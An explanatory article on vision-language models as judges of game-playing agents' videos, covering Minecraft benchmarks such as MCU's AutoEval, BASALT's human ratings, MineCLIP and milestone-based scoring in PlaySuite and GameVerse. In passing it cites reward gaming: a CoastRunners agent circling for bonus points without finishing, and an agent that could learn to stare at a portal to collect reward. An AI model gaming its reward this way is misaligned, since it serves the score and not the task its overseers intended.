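# Vision-language models as judges of agent videos in open-ended games

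## Why are open-ended games judged from video?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes text and images or video frames as input and answers in text. Since about 2023, researchers who build game-playing agents have used VLMs as judges. They record the agent's play, give the VLM the recording and a description of the task, and ask it how well the agent did. They do this mainly for open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable outcomes and no complete test for success in the game's code.

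Code can check some tasks in open-ended games, but others need a person or a model to look at the result. Minecraft, a game in which players dig up, collect and place blocks in a large generated world, has both kinds. If the task is to mine one diamond, code can search the game's list of everything the player carries. Decorating a cave is harder to check. For this task, *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Minecraft benchmark, gives the agent ten torches, ten poppies, two item frames, five flower pots and five portions of red dye, and leaves the rest to the agent. Code could count the torches on the walls, but then an agent that put all ten in a clump by the entrance would get full marks, and one that arranged the flowers with care but left the torches in its pack would get none.

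### The scoring problem

A rollout is one recorded attempt by an agent at a task. Many papers call it a trajectory, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, a dataset of Minecraft play, write it as a sequence:

τ = [s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_N, a_N]

Here s is a state and a is the action (keys and mouse movements) the player took in it. The recordings contain 20 such pairs per second of play, or 1,200 per minute.

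In *BEDD*, "state" means one frame of the video, the picture on the player's screen. Elsewhere, and from here on, game state means the game's internal record of positions, inventory, health and events, much of which never appears on screen. The appendices to *MineDojo* (2022), a research platform built on Minecraft, list what a program can read from that record: the player's coordinates, the name and quantity of the items in each of 36 inventory slots, the blocks immediately around the player, food and oxygen levels, and the source of any damage.

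Zheng and colleagues state the scoring problem as the search for a function f that takes a task description T and a trajectory and returns a normalized score:

f(T, τ) ∈ [0, 1]

For the diamond, f is easy to write. It equals 1 if a diamond turns up in the inventory and 0 if none does. Code of this kind is a programmatic metric, a score that a program computes from the game state or from fixed rules applied to the screen. For the cave, nobody knows how to write f down. A video judge, meaning a VLM that receives frames of a rollout along with instructions, supplies an estimate instead:

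f̂(T, R, o₁, …, o_k) ≈ f(T, τ)

The o's are the k frames that the researchers give the judge, and R is the rubric, the written criteria for what to look for and what each score means. The estimate can be wrong because the frames leave out something important or because the judge misreads them.

When a judge has to decide whether an event happened, a false positive means reporting an event or success that didn't happen, and a false negative means failing to report one that did. These terms suit the diamond task better than the cave task, because sensible people can disagree about whether a cave looks decorated. For tasks like the cave, researchers usually measure human agreement instead, which is how closely the judge's scores match those of people who watched the same videos.

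### Three reasons for lacking a metric

Researchers end up without a programmatic metric for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what they can later check a judge against.

Some goals depend on how well the agent does something. One task in the MineRL BASALT competition, a Minecraft contest, asks the agent to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Milani and colleagues broke down the human ratings and found that the winning 2022 agent made waterfalls at a rate fairly close to that of human players, but did poorly at choosing a good location and taking a good photograph. A check for falling water would have missed both failings. Agents can also exploit simple rules. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that found it could circle forever collecting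 bonus points and never finish the race. The BEDD team used some crude stand-ins for success, such as counting right mouse clicks to estimate how many blocks a player had placed, but warned others not to train agents on them.

Sometimes the goal is perfectly definite and the game is closed. "Gather wood" has a right answer, but a commercial game may give outside programs no way to read it. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), Google DeepMind's first report on its SIMA agent, makes the point that such games were never built to report whether a player has completed an arbitrary instruction. For the successor agent, the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, sorted its evaluations by what each environment allowed:

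- In research environments and in Minecraft, code read the game state directly.
- In commercial games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky, code read the screen, using text recognition on pop-ups and menus, rules about pixel colors, and the agent's own key presses. This covers only outcomes that leave some such detectable sign.
- For tasks where neither approach was practical, people watched the videos. The team collected five ratings per video because raters did not always agree.

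Even an open game can lack the fact a program needs to check whether an agent has completed a task. For the task "Find an ocean", the Minecraft simulator has no exact record of where the oceans are in a randomly generated world. A program could search the world block by block, but the *MineDojo* appendices describe this as prohibitive.

Some benchmarks also have too many games for anyone to write a checker for each, even though a programmer could probably write a decent one for any single game. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on 5,734 independently made games from the sites PyWeek and itch.io, while the largest earlier benchmark in its comparison has 23. The games run on different engines and share no scoring interface.

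Whether an agent finished a level usually has a definite answer, even in a closed game or one of thousands from itch.io, and a patient person could often find it by watching the recording. A judge can therefore be plainly wrong about such a task. When the task is decoration, even full access to the game's internal records would not settle how well the agent did, and the best available standard is the judgment of a group of people who partly disagree.

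### From human raters to prompted models

For a long time, most work on game-playing agents used games with scores. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a tradition of standardized outcomes that includes general game playing and the Atari games. It discusses BASALT alongside this tradition, as a benchmark with hard-to-specify tasks, no reward functions and human comparisons.

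Shah and colleagues proposed BASALT for the 2021 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its four tasks were to find a cave, make and photograph a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village and lure a pair of animals into it, and build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Each task came with a paragraph of English and no reward function, the code that normally tells a learning agent how well it is doing. The *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that teams could use any approach to build their agents.

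To score the agents, the organizers showed a human rater the task description and two videos, and asked which agent had done better. They used the TrueSkill rating system to estimate each agent's skill, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from many such comparisons. They then rescaled the scores within each task to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no task would dominate, and averaged each agent's scores over the four tasks.

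Shah and colleagues called human evaluation "an unavoidable evil", arguing that any other metric would probably need a formal specification, which the tasks lacked. They accepted that a second group of raters would not reproduce the same judgments exactly, and that raters might give weight to features that hardly matter. Raters also declared a draw in 80% of comparisons in 2021 and in 27% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that the organizers had meanwhile switched from hired contractors to the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, so better agents may not fully explain the drop. Large differences were still clear. Two expert human players scored 2.43 and 2.17 on the rescaled measure, while the best agent scored 0.73 and an agent acting at random scored −1.35.

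BEDD collected the competition's material for reuse: 13,928 videos of people attempting the four tasks, and 3,049 pairwise comparisons among 17 agents and human players. The comparisons took 65 workers a total of 273 hours, or a little over five minutes per comparison, partly because the workers answered detailed questions and justified their choices in writing. A researcher with a new agent can reuse the old videos but has to pay for new comparisons. Milani and colleagues therefore asked for automated evaluation for quick feedback during development, but required human raters for final results.

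*MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to automate judging, divided Minecraft tasks into two kinds. Its 1,581 programmatic tasks, such as "obtain 1 diamond", each have a success function that reads the current game state and returns 0 or 1. Its 1,560 creative tasks, such as "race by riding a pig", have a description and starting conditions but no success function. BASALT had needed a crowd of raters for four tasks of this second kind.

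For the creative tasks they trained MineCLIP, a model that measures how well a short clip matches a sentence. It extends CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches still images to captions. The training material was 640,000 pairs, each made of a YouTube clip of Minecraft play and the words spoken at that moment. Training rewards the model for scoring true pairs above mismatched ones. To score a clip, MineCLIP does the following:

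1. An image encoder turns each of 16 frames into a list of 512 numbers.
2. A second component merges the 16 lists into one that represents the clip. One version of MineCLIP just averages them, so a clip played backwards would get the same result. Another uses a small neural network that takes account of order.
3. A text encoder turns the goal, say "shear a sheep", into a comparable list, and does the same for some wrong descriptions such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep".
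4. From the similarities, the model computes P, the probability that the clip matches the goal and not one of the wrong descriptions.

When Fan and colleagues used this as a reward for training agents, they subtracted what blind guessing would achieve. With n descriptions in total the reward is

r = max(P − 1/n, 0)

so with four descriptions, a P of 0.90 gives a reward of 0.65 and a P of 0.20 gives nothing. For goals that stand still, such as a portal, they rewarded the change in P from one step to the next, because an agent paid for P itself could learn to stare at the portal from a distance.

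To judge a whole rollout, the researchers averaged its step-by-step scores. They then used a clustering algorithm to split the averages from all rollouts into a high and a low group, and counted a rollout as a success if its average was above the midpoint between the two group centers. This method requires a batch with both successes and failures, because the algorithm would split even a batch of only failures into two groups.

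They tested the verdicts on four tasks, with 100 successful and 100 failed rollouts for each as labeled by people. Their measure was the F1 score, which falls as false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) pile up relative to true positives (TP):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

On a scale of 0 to 100, the order-sensitive version scored 98.7 for finding a portal to the Nether (another of the game's worlds), 100 for finding an ocean, 99.4 for digging a hole and 97.4 for laying carpet. These tasks can be judged by whether the right thing fills the screen. On another set of clips, from YouTube, the same version scored 95.9 for riding a minecart but only 63.7 for building a house, for which the averaging version scored 37.4. The method was therefore weakest on a building task, the kind for which a judge is most useful. It also did much worse than newer judges in later comparisons.

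General-purpose VLMs offered a different route, because people can ask them questions in words. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) gives the model an image or a short clip and asks whether the agent succeeded, for example "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Its detectors still needed training on labeled examples. Later that year, *Creative Agents* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) skipped this training and prompted GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, to judge Minecraft buildings. GPT-4V looked at screenshots of finished buildings and either picked the better of two or scored one for correctness, complexity, quality and functionality.

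Zhang and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of 49 people. The model picked the same building as the human majority 62.5% of the time, and comparisons based on its overall scores agreed with the human ones 67% of the time. They took this as evidence that the method is reliable, which seems generous because guessing would agree about half the time. However, the people and the model ranked the same two agents highest. Later work, including MCU, used frames from the whole attempt instead of screenshots of the result.

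### What a judge receives and returns

The judge usually receives a description of the task, selected frames in order, and instructions, often with a rubric. Some designs supply two rollouts of the same task for comparison. The judge answers in text, in a format fixed in advance so that a program can read it: yes or no, a level on a short scale, a number, a preference between two rollouts, or a list of events with times. Researchers often also ask for the visible evidence behind the verdict, so that a person can check it against that moment in the video.

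The judge's input normally includes no game state beyond what the game draws on the screen. A judge can credit the agent with a diamond only if one of the selected frames shows the agent picking it up or carrying it.

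## How does a judge score a recording against a written rubric?

AutoEval, the video judge in MCU, is a useful example because Zheng and colleagues published its prompts and samples of its output. The judge is GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and it does two jobs. Before it sees any recording, it writes a rubric for the task. Later it receives frames from a rollout together with that rubric, and scores the rollout on six dimensions. MineStudio's *Automatic Evaluation Pipeline*, the documentation for the released code, describes them roughly as follows:

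- **Task progress:** how much of the task the agent completed.
- **Action control:** whether it moved precisely and avoided needless actions.
- **Material usage:** whether it used appropriate materials.
- **Task efficiency:** how quickly and economically it worked.
- **Error recognition:** whether it noticed and fixed its mistakes.
- **Creative attempts:** whether it tried anything inventive or decorative beyond what the task required.

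### Scoring a snow golem

One of MCU's building tasks is to make a snow golem, a kind of walking snowman. A Minecraft player does this by stacking two blocks of snow and putting a carved pumpkin on top. Zheng and colleagues published AutoEval's verdict on a failed attempt.

GPT-4o first sets up the world by writing game commands that give the agent its materials. Its instructions are to supply more than the task needs but never the finished product. The researchers then run the commands in a Minecraft simulator to check that they work.

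Next, GPT-4o writes the rubric from a prompt containing the task description, the dimensions and a few hints about the game. One hint, for example, is that for crafting tasks it should consider whether the agent opened the recipe book (a menu of things the player can make) and which item the agent was supposed to make. MineStudio keeps one file of criteria per task, and the judge uses the same file for every agent.

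Finally, the judge receives the criteria and every thirtieth frame of the recording, or one frame per 1.5 seconds of play. For each dimension, it describes the visible evidence in at most 50 words, without copying phrases from the rubric, and then gives a score. The table below shows the levels and shortened evidence from the published verdict, alongside illustrative criteria.

| Dimension | Criterion (illustrative) | Evidence the judge gave | Level |
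|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | Stacks two snow blocks, adds the pumpkin, and a golem appears | Stacked the blocks and put the pumpkin on top, but no golem appeared | Partially |
| Action control | Places blocks only where the golem needs them | Placed several unnecessary snow blocks around the structure | Barely |
| Error recognition | Sees that no golem has appeared and rebuilds | Did not correct the pumpkin after the failure | Barely |
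| Creative attempts | Adds something extra, such as a pen for the golem | No creative attempts or decorations | None |
| Task efficiency | Finishes quickly, with few wasted blocks | Took too long and did not finish | Barely |
| Material usage | Uses snow blocks and a carved pumpkin | Had the right materials but did not use them effectively | Partially |

The rating prompt uses a scale from 0 to 1, where "barely" means 0.1 to 0.3, "partially" 0.4 to 0.6, and "mostly" 0.7 to 0.9. The body of the paper describes a different scale, with five levels from "very poor" to "excellent", spaced 0.25 apart. The numbers are close, but labels like "poor" and "fair" describe how well the agent did, while those in the prompt describe how far its behavior "relates" to the rule.

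A person can check the judge's written evidence. In this case, it describes the agent building exactly the arrangement that should produce a golem, yet apparently no golem appeared. The agent may have placed the pumpkin too early, because the game creates a golem only if the pumpkin goes on last, or the judge may have misread a frame. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Asking for the evidence first also lets the score depend on it, because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end. If the score came first, the evidence may only justify it. *RoboJudge* (2026), which tests VLMs as judges of AI-generated robot videos, uses the same order. A judge can still describe something that never happened and then score it. MCU's prompt also weakens the approach a little by asking for evidence "if you believe the agent complies with the rule", which suggests that the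 judge should decide first.

### Writing the criteria before watching

With a rubric written in advance, the judge applies the same standard to every agent. Without one, it might penalize a behavior in one video and overlook it in another. Written criteria also brought AutoEval's verdicts closer to those of human players.

A rubric may leave out a valid way to do the task. Zheng and colleagues define each basic task by its goal, whatever tools or methods the agent uses. They mention that a player can get wool by killing sheep, crafting it from string or trading with villagers. If GPT-4o's criteria for getting wool were to find a sheep, approach it and take its wool, an agent that made wool from string would complete the task but meet none of the criteria.

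As a partial safeguard, the rating prompt instructs the judge to treat any examples in the rubric as examples only and to consider everything that fits the dimension. This helps only if the judge counts string as a material for wool, and the judge is the same model that left string out of the rubric. The researchers built extra constraints and checks into the task setup partly because GPT-4o sometimes confuses the rules of the game. Running the setup commands in the simulator exposes faulty commands but not criteria missing from the rubric.

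Some benchmarks from 2026 produce their rubrics differently. Most of them evaluate coding agents that write whole games, so the recordings show how well a game works rather than how well an agent plays. The judge still compares each recording with written criteria.

For *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), human annotators write a rubric of at most 24 items for each game and test it on a replay of a reference solution. If the replay doesn't show the evidence an item requires, the annotator revises the rubric and the game's specification, then tests again. The rubrics exclude sound because the judge receives only images. This procedure catches criteria that no recording could satisfy, but it is less likely to catch a valid approach that the rubric omits, because the reference solution might take the same approach as the rubric.

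*GameXpert-Bench* (2026) creates its rubric only after every model has finished its version of a game. An AI agent then examines all the versions, lists the events that a player can experience in them, and does an initial sort into core and bonus events. The rubric can therefore include an idea that nobody foresaw, as long as one model used it. But the rubric also depends on which models took part, so a new model with a new idea may require a new rubric.

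A recording may also fail to show whether the game meets a criterion. For example, a judge watching a video can tell whether a door opens only if someone tries it in the recording. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), which covers 200 browser games with human-written rubrics, the judge plays the game itself with clicks and key presses, so it can try the door.

### Six scores or one average

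Zheng and colleagues report the six dimensions separately, and their main results table contains only task progress. Someone who wants a single number for each agent might be tempted to average them. If each level in the snow golem verdict counts as the middle of its range, the average is

(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 6 ≈ 0.27

This number doesn't show that the agent had the right materials and, according to the judge, the right structure. An agent that wandered around for a while and did a little of everything badly could have gotten the same number.

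An average can also put two rollouts in the wrong order. In an invented example, two agents try to make a golem, and their scores are listed in the order of the table. The first agent makes a golem, but clumsily, and gets 1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The second works neatly but never makes one, and gets 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The agent that failed has the higher average, 0.52 against 0.32.

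Some dimensions don't apply to every rollout. The prompt tells the judge to give 0 when the agent's behavior doesn't relate to a rule. Taken literally, this means an agent that makes no mistakes should get 0 for error recognition, because it had nothing to correct. Creativity also doesn't fit a task like mining a diamond. STEVE-1, one of the agents the researchers tested, averaged 7.7% for creativity on tasks that code can check and 4.7% on creative tasks. Its task progress was 15.8 points lower on the creative tasks (22.6%, compared with 38.4%). Averaging all six dimensions would shrink that gap by about a third, to 10.8 points.

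The prompt limits task progress, the main score, to the key steps of the task and excludes "artistic qualities". When the task is to decorate a cave, the main score therefore leaves out how the cave looks, even though a video judge was needed to assess that. The judge can reward appearance only under the creative attempts criterion.

Later benchmarks average a narrower set of criteria. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on 3D worlds, combines six criteria for appearance, which are shape and construction, materials, lighting, composition, detail and style. It measures other things, such as whether a character can walk around, separately. Each visual criterion has five levels, from absent to exceptional, with upper limits of 0, 0.34, 0.64, 0.84 and 1. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026) averages the items that come from the user's request and keeps art and presentation separate,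 because nobody had requested general polish. Its judge, GPT-5.6, also receives the results of code checks as facts, so it doesn't have to infer them from the pictures.

In *GameRecreationBench* (2026), coding agents try to rebuild an existing game. The judge compares recordings of the copy with recordings of the original and marks each criterion as full, partial or zero, but does not give a total. Each mark must come with a reason, the status of the evidence and the stretches of video that support the mark. A person can then dispute one mark without working out how it affected an overall impression.

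### Rating one video or comparing two

AutoEval uses a second prompt to compare two rollouts of the same task. For each dimension, the judge answers "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad". In a published example, two agents had to build a dirt pillar. The agent in video A placed some blocks sideways and never reached a reasonable height, while the agent in video B built straight up and did reach one. The judge preferred B on every dimension except creativity, which it called a tie.

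Comparing two recordings is often easier than rating one, because the judge only has to notice a difference and doesn't need a fixed idea of what a score of 0.5 means. But a comparison doesn't show whether either agent did well, which is presumably why Zheng and colleagues included the fourth answer.

A second test in *GameRecreationBench* gave Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, the same frames, rubric and prompt as the regular judge. It scored every system between 5.1 and 7.9 points higher, so a system's absolute score depends a good deal on which model judges it. The order of the systems depends less on the judge. Because the increases differ by at most 2.8 points, any two systems more than 2.8 points apart stay in the same order under both judges.

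Rating n rollouts takes n calls to the judge, but comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, each with the frames of two videos. That is 45 comparisons for 10 rollouts and 4,950 for 100. A sample of the pairs may be enough, as in the BASALT competition.

*3D GameDev Arena* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents, limits the number by comparing each new game only with a small, fixed set of reference games. It places them on a Bradley-Terry scale, which gives each game a strength s such that

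P(game g beats reference r) = s_g / (s_g + s_r)

A game with three times the strength of a reference should win 75% of comparisons with it. Because the references never change, a new entrant doesn't affect the other scores.

The same benchmark uses a rubric for playability, which covers whether the game responds clearly to the player's actions and whether the player knows the current state of the game. The judge looks at one game at a time and picks a level, or abstains if the frames don't show enough. The benchmark also reports what fraction of the planned situations the judge could observe. AutoEval's rating prompt has no option to abstain, so the judge has to give a number even for something that happened between two frames.

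Zheng and colleagues tested AutoEval against human preferences between two videos by having the judge rate each video separately and predicting that people would prefer the one with the higher score. They didn't use the comparison prompt, so their results for paired videos are evidence about the rating prompt and don't show whether a direct comparison would do better or worse.

### What does "task progress" measure?

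MCU's results table contains four agents. STEVE-1 receives a text instruction, and GROOT receives a video of someone doing the task. The two versions of VPT, an OpenAI agent, receive no instruction whatever. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of how VPT works, explains that its training began with 70,000 hours of video of people playing Minecraft. The RL version then had further training by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, with a diamond pickaxe as the goal. Neither version has any means of finding out that the task is to make a cake, yet both do respectably on the crafting tasks:

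| Agent | Instruction | Cake | Clock | Crafting table | Diamond sword | Ladder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | Text | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| VPT (RL) | None | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GROOT | Video | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| VPT (BC) | None | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

One explanation is that VPT really did complete some of the steps it got partial credit for. The agent starts each of these tasks with the necessary materials, and VPT has learned what people do with materials. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an experiment with a version that did accept text. In crafting, the instruction seemed to matter less than what a human player would probably make next with the available resources. An agent like this may complete some of the right steps just by doing what players usually do.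 On a harder task, making a crafting table with no starting materials, VPT (RL) scored 0.90 and STEVE-1 scored 0.45. Zheng and colleagues attribute such results to VPT's training, which is plausible because a player who wants a diamond pickaxe has to make a crafting table first.

Habit explains the cake score less well. When VPT (RL) had the materials for all three items, it scored higher on the cake and the clock than on the crafting table, even though making a diamond pickaxe requires neither a cake nor a clock.

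The other explanation is that the judge is lenient. The rating prompt awards 0.4 to 0.6 for behavior that "partially relates" to the rules. An agent that opens the crafting menu, moves some ingredients around and closes the menu has done something related to making a cake, though it may have made no progress. *RoboJudge* uses a stricter prompt, which requires that the robot has achieved the goal by the end, "not merely approached" it, and reserves the top mark for full completion.

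MCU's scoring of combined tasks is generous too, in this case by design. For a task of the form "a and b, or c", the judge calculates

score = max((a + b)/2, c)

An agent that has to find a melon and mine a lodestone, but only finds the melon, scores 0.5 rather than the 0 it would get under a strict success test.

The averages can't show which explanation is right. Each figure in the table summarizes 30 runs, and a score of 0.55 could mean that VPT succeeded in 55% of them and did nothing useful in the rest, or that it got about halfway every time. Success rates reported elsewhere suggest that full successes were rare. *OpenHA* (2025) evaluated agents on hundreds of hand-checked Minecraft tasks and found that VPT completed 0.8% of its attempts at tasks involving menus, such as crafting and smelting, while STEVE-1 completed 3.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with MCU's because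 the tasks were different, but 0.8% is far below 0.55. The low rate is compatible with both explanations, since an agent can make real progress and still not finish.

Reading task progress as a success rate is badly misleading, and it has already happened in the literature. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025), which introduces another Minecraft agent, reports the same 0.41 and 0.55 for VPT's crafting as average success rates. Some later studies use MCU's tasks but replace the graded score. *MineEvolve* (2026) uses 70 of them and counts each run as a success or a failure, and *GROW* (2026) uses more than 800 and also measures how many steps an agent takes to finish. Replacing the graded score removes the ambiguity, but only for tasks with a definite end.

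A fairly simple experiment could test whether VPT earned its credit or the judge was lenient. VPT receives no instruction, so its behavior in a given world doesn't depend on the task being judged. Researchers could have the judge score VPT's recordings from the ladder task twice, once with the ladder rubric and once with the rubric for a clock, which the agent had no materials to make. If the credit was earned, the second score should be close to zero. If it stays around 0.5, the judge is rewarding activity in general.

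They could then compare the scores with the game state. MCU's simulator records the agent's inventory for use in evaluation, and *STEVE-1* (2023) shows how to use such records. It measures early progress by the most logs, seeds and dirt blocks the agent held at any time, and by how far the agent got from its starting point. For the ladder, code could check whether the agent ever made one, or at least obtained the sticks for it. Runs in which it did neither should score 0 for task progress. It would also help to run STEVE-1 in the same worlds with the right instruction and with a wrong one, to find out how much of its 0.57 depends on the instruction. MCU's table also lacks an agent that stands still, which would show the lowest score the judge gives in practice.

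## How is progress scored from visible milestones?

A task progress score like VPT's 0.55 combines what the judge thinks happened in a recording with how much credit it thinks that deserves. Some benchmarks separate the two by asking the judge only which milestones it can see. A milestone is a definite event that counts as progress, such as entering a new area. A fixed rule then turns the judge's answers into a score, and anyone can apply a different rule to the same answers without running the judge again.

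PlaySuite uses the same short list of events for its 5,734 games. GameVerse, a benchmark of 15 well-known games, has a separate list for each game that needs one.

### The same events for every game

Nearly all of PlaySuite's games come from itch.io. A run of one of these games lasts 300 seconds of game time, and the agent acts about 100 times. The judge, a fairly small open model called Qwen3.5-9B, receives one frame per second, along with the game's title, genre, description and controls.

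Varghese and colleagues have the judge fill in a form with questions about whether something is "visible at least once anywhere in the video", and tell it not to rate quality, skill or overall progress. For each event it reports, the judge also gives a time and describes what is on the screen at that moment. A program then checks the conditions in the following table in order and stops at the first one that holds.

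| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4, Completed | A victory screen, or credits after finishing the game |
| 3, Substantial | A completed checkpoint or objective, or both a new area and a score increase |
| 2, Partial | A new area or a score increase |
| 1, Minimal | The game visibly responds to the player, with at least two distinct interactions |
| 0, None | None of the above |

The prompt defines the events fairly narrowly. A score increase means that a number or bar on the screen goes up, whether it shows points, money or some other resource. Scrolling within one screen doesn't count as reaching a new area, and a game-over screen doesn't count as winning. An objective is complete only if the game displays an explicit sign of it, such as a "level clear" message. If the judge is unsure, it has to answer no.

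In an invented run through a small platform game, the agent leaves the title screen after eight seconds, then runs and jumps for a while. At 1:12 it picks up a coin, and the counter goes from 0 to 1. At 2:40 it walks through a door into a cave that hasn't appeared before. At 3:05 it falls into a pit and dies, and it spends the rest of the run jumping against a wall. The run gets level 3 because the video shows both a new area and a score increase, but no victory screen or completed objective. Without the new area it would get level 2, and without the new area or the score increase, level 1. The death and the two wasted minutes don't affect the level because the scoring rule ignores the form's entries for deaths and getting stuck.

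One coin and one door are therefore enough for "substantial" progress, whether the game takes five minutes or ten hours. Varghese and colleagues warn against treating the average level as the fraction of a game completed. The best agent on the itch.io games averaged 1.02 out of 4. Like MCU's averages, this could come from a little progress in most games or a lot in a few. The researchers also report how often each agent reached level 2 or higher, which is easier to interpret. Among agents with no record of their earlier moves, the best did so in 19.5% of runs.

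A run can also reach a higher level without meeting the conditions for the lower ones. In a game where money comes in by itself, an agent that never presses a useful key can get level 2, because the amount on the screen goes up. This may partly explain why agents averaged 0.89 on simulation games and 0.86 on strategy games, where such counters are common, but only 0.61 on puzzles and 0.54 on adventures. Puzzles and adventures may also be harder. As with MCU, an agent that does nothing would be a useful baseline.

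The main advantage of general events is that nobody has to write anything for a new game. Judging also takes little compute. One GPU (the type of chip that runs these models) judges about 277 full-length videos an hour, so all of one agent's itch.io runs take roughly 20 hours. Varghese and colleagues built a viewer that shows each video overlaid with the agent's actions and the judge's reported events, so a person can check a single event without watching the whole run.

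### A list from an expert's walkthrough

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GameVerse*, tested seven VLMs as players. Eight of their 15 games already supply a usable number, such as the points in 2048 or the checkpoints an agent passes in the racing game Forza Horizon 5. For the other seven, they used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, in two steps:

1. Gemini watches a walkthrough, which is a recording of an expert completing the task, and lists the milestones in order. Each has a time, a title and a description. The researchers took the walkthroughs from the top search results on video sites.
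2. Gemini looks at frames from the agent's play and marks each milestone as completed or not, with evidence. It ignores the times, because the agent may be much slower than the expert. If a milestone is unclear or only partly complete, Gemini has to mark it as not completed.

The score is simply

S = milestones completed / milestones listed

The milestone list for Ace Attorney, a courtroom game, has nine items, including identifying the victim and exposing a contradiction about the time of the crime. An agent that reaches three of them scores 3/9, or 33 on the results' 0-to-100 scale.

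The researchers say they verified all the milestones by hand. They also counted how many extracted milestones were inaccurate, and asked ten video game experts to rate from 0 to 1 how well each list represented the game's important moments.

| Game | Task | Milestones extracted | Inaccurate | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baba Is You | First two levels | 8 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| Ace Attorney | First chapter | 9 | 0% | 1.00 |
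| Civilization VI | Tutorial | 12 | 17% | 0.81 |
| Scene Investigators | Demo case | 17 | 11% | 0.95 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | Three early levels | 19 | 5% | 0.78 |
| Genshin Impact | Prologue | 7 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Chapter 1 | 10 | 10% | 0.87 |

These percentages mean that about seven of the 82 milestones were inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini mostly got the overall scene right and made its mistakes in details, such as the description of a character or object. Because the second step compares the agent's play with these descriptions, an agent could do exactly what the expert did and still lose credit. Checking the list once prevents this for every later run and is much less work than watching every run. But it makes the method depend on people, even though Zhang and colleagues present it as working without manual annotation.

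The scoring lists also differ from the extracted ones. Scene Investigators, a detective game, has 12 milestones for scoring, and Baba Is You, a puzzle game, has 9. Presumably people merged, split or dropped some, though the paper doesn't explain the changes. The scores for Baba Is You don't quite fit the formula either. Several agents scored exactly 80 on every attempt, which is impossible with 9 equally weighted milestones. Averaging the scores for two levels would give 80 if the agents reached 4 out of 4 milestones on the first and 3 out of 5 on the second. That would match the paper's description of strong agents getting stuck at the fourth milestone of the second level.

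### General events or a game-specific list?

A list of milestones written for one game can record progress that a rule based on general events would not. The first trial in Ace Attorney takes place mostly in a courtroom, and an agent advances by choosing the right evidence. It could expose several contradictions without entering a new area, raising a score or completing a marked objective. Under PlaySuite's rule, the agent might then stay at level 1 until the verdict, while its GameVerse score would rise by 11 points with each milestone.

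How finely the scores distinguish between players depends on where the milestones fall. On Genshin Impact, a large open-world adventure, all seven VLMs scored 14.3, or one milestone out of seven, and they got the same score after watching an expert play. All had learned the basic controls, but none had reached and activated a statue, the second milestone. Some may have gotten much closer to the statue than others, but there are no milestones in between to record the difference. Human beginners averaged 63.3 on the same task. In Plants vs. Zombies, where the expert passed 19 milestones in only about six minutes, the VLMs' first attempts scored between 26.1 and 51.1.

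Some of those 19 milestones are events the game triggers on its own schedule, such as the arrival of the first zombie or the announcement of a huge wave. An agent that reaches them has survived that long, but it may not have done anything else well. This could be one reason the experts rated this list lowest.

A more serious problem, which rubrics share, is that a walkthrough may leave out valid ways to play. The Civilization VI list includes "Declare Surprise War", capturing an enemy settler (a unit that founds cities), and founding a city with it. A player who declared war more formally and founded the city with their own settler would miss all three milestones and score at most 9/12, or 75, even after capturing the enemy capital. This may be rare in a tutorial, which guides the player, and the three human experts who tried it all scored 100. In Scene Investigators, experts averaged 94.2.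 The list for that game includes individual clues, such as a birthday card and a letter in a drawer. An expert could lose points by solving the case without one of them, but also by simply overlooking a clue.

Careful wording can remove some of this bias. *AgentVidBench* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about videos. It turns the instruction to read a model code with a text-recognition tool into a milestone that only requires reading the code correctly. The judge's scores remained useful after such changes. For Civilization VI, the list could require a third city without specifying where the settler came from. Rewording doesn't help if a player has a good reason to skip the event, as when a clue is unnecessary.

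Zhang and colleagues also use the GameVerse walkthroughs to teach players, which makes improvement harder to measure. The benchmark tests whether players improve after watching a recording of their own failure and the expert video that supplied the milestones. Human beginners went from 54.1 to 96.4 on Civilization VI after watching the expert video. They probably learned to play better, but they had also just seen nearly everything on the milestone list. Someone who learned equally well from an expert who took a different route might have gained fewer points. A second walkthrough, used only for scoring, would help separate better play from familiarity with the milestones.

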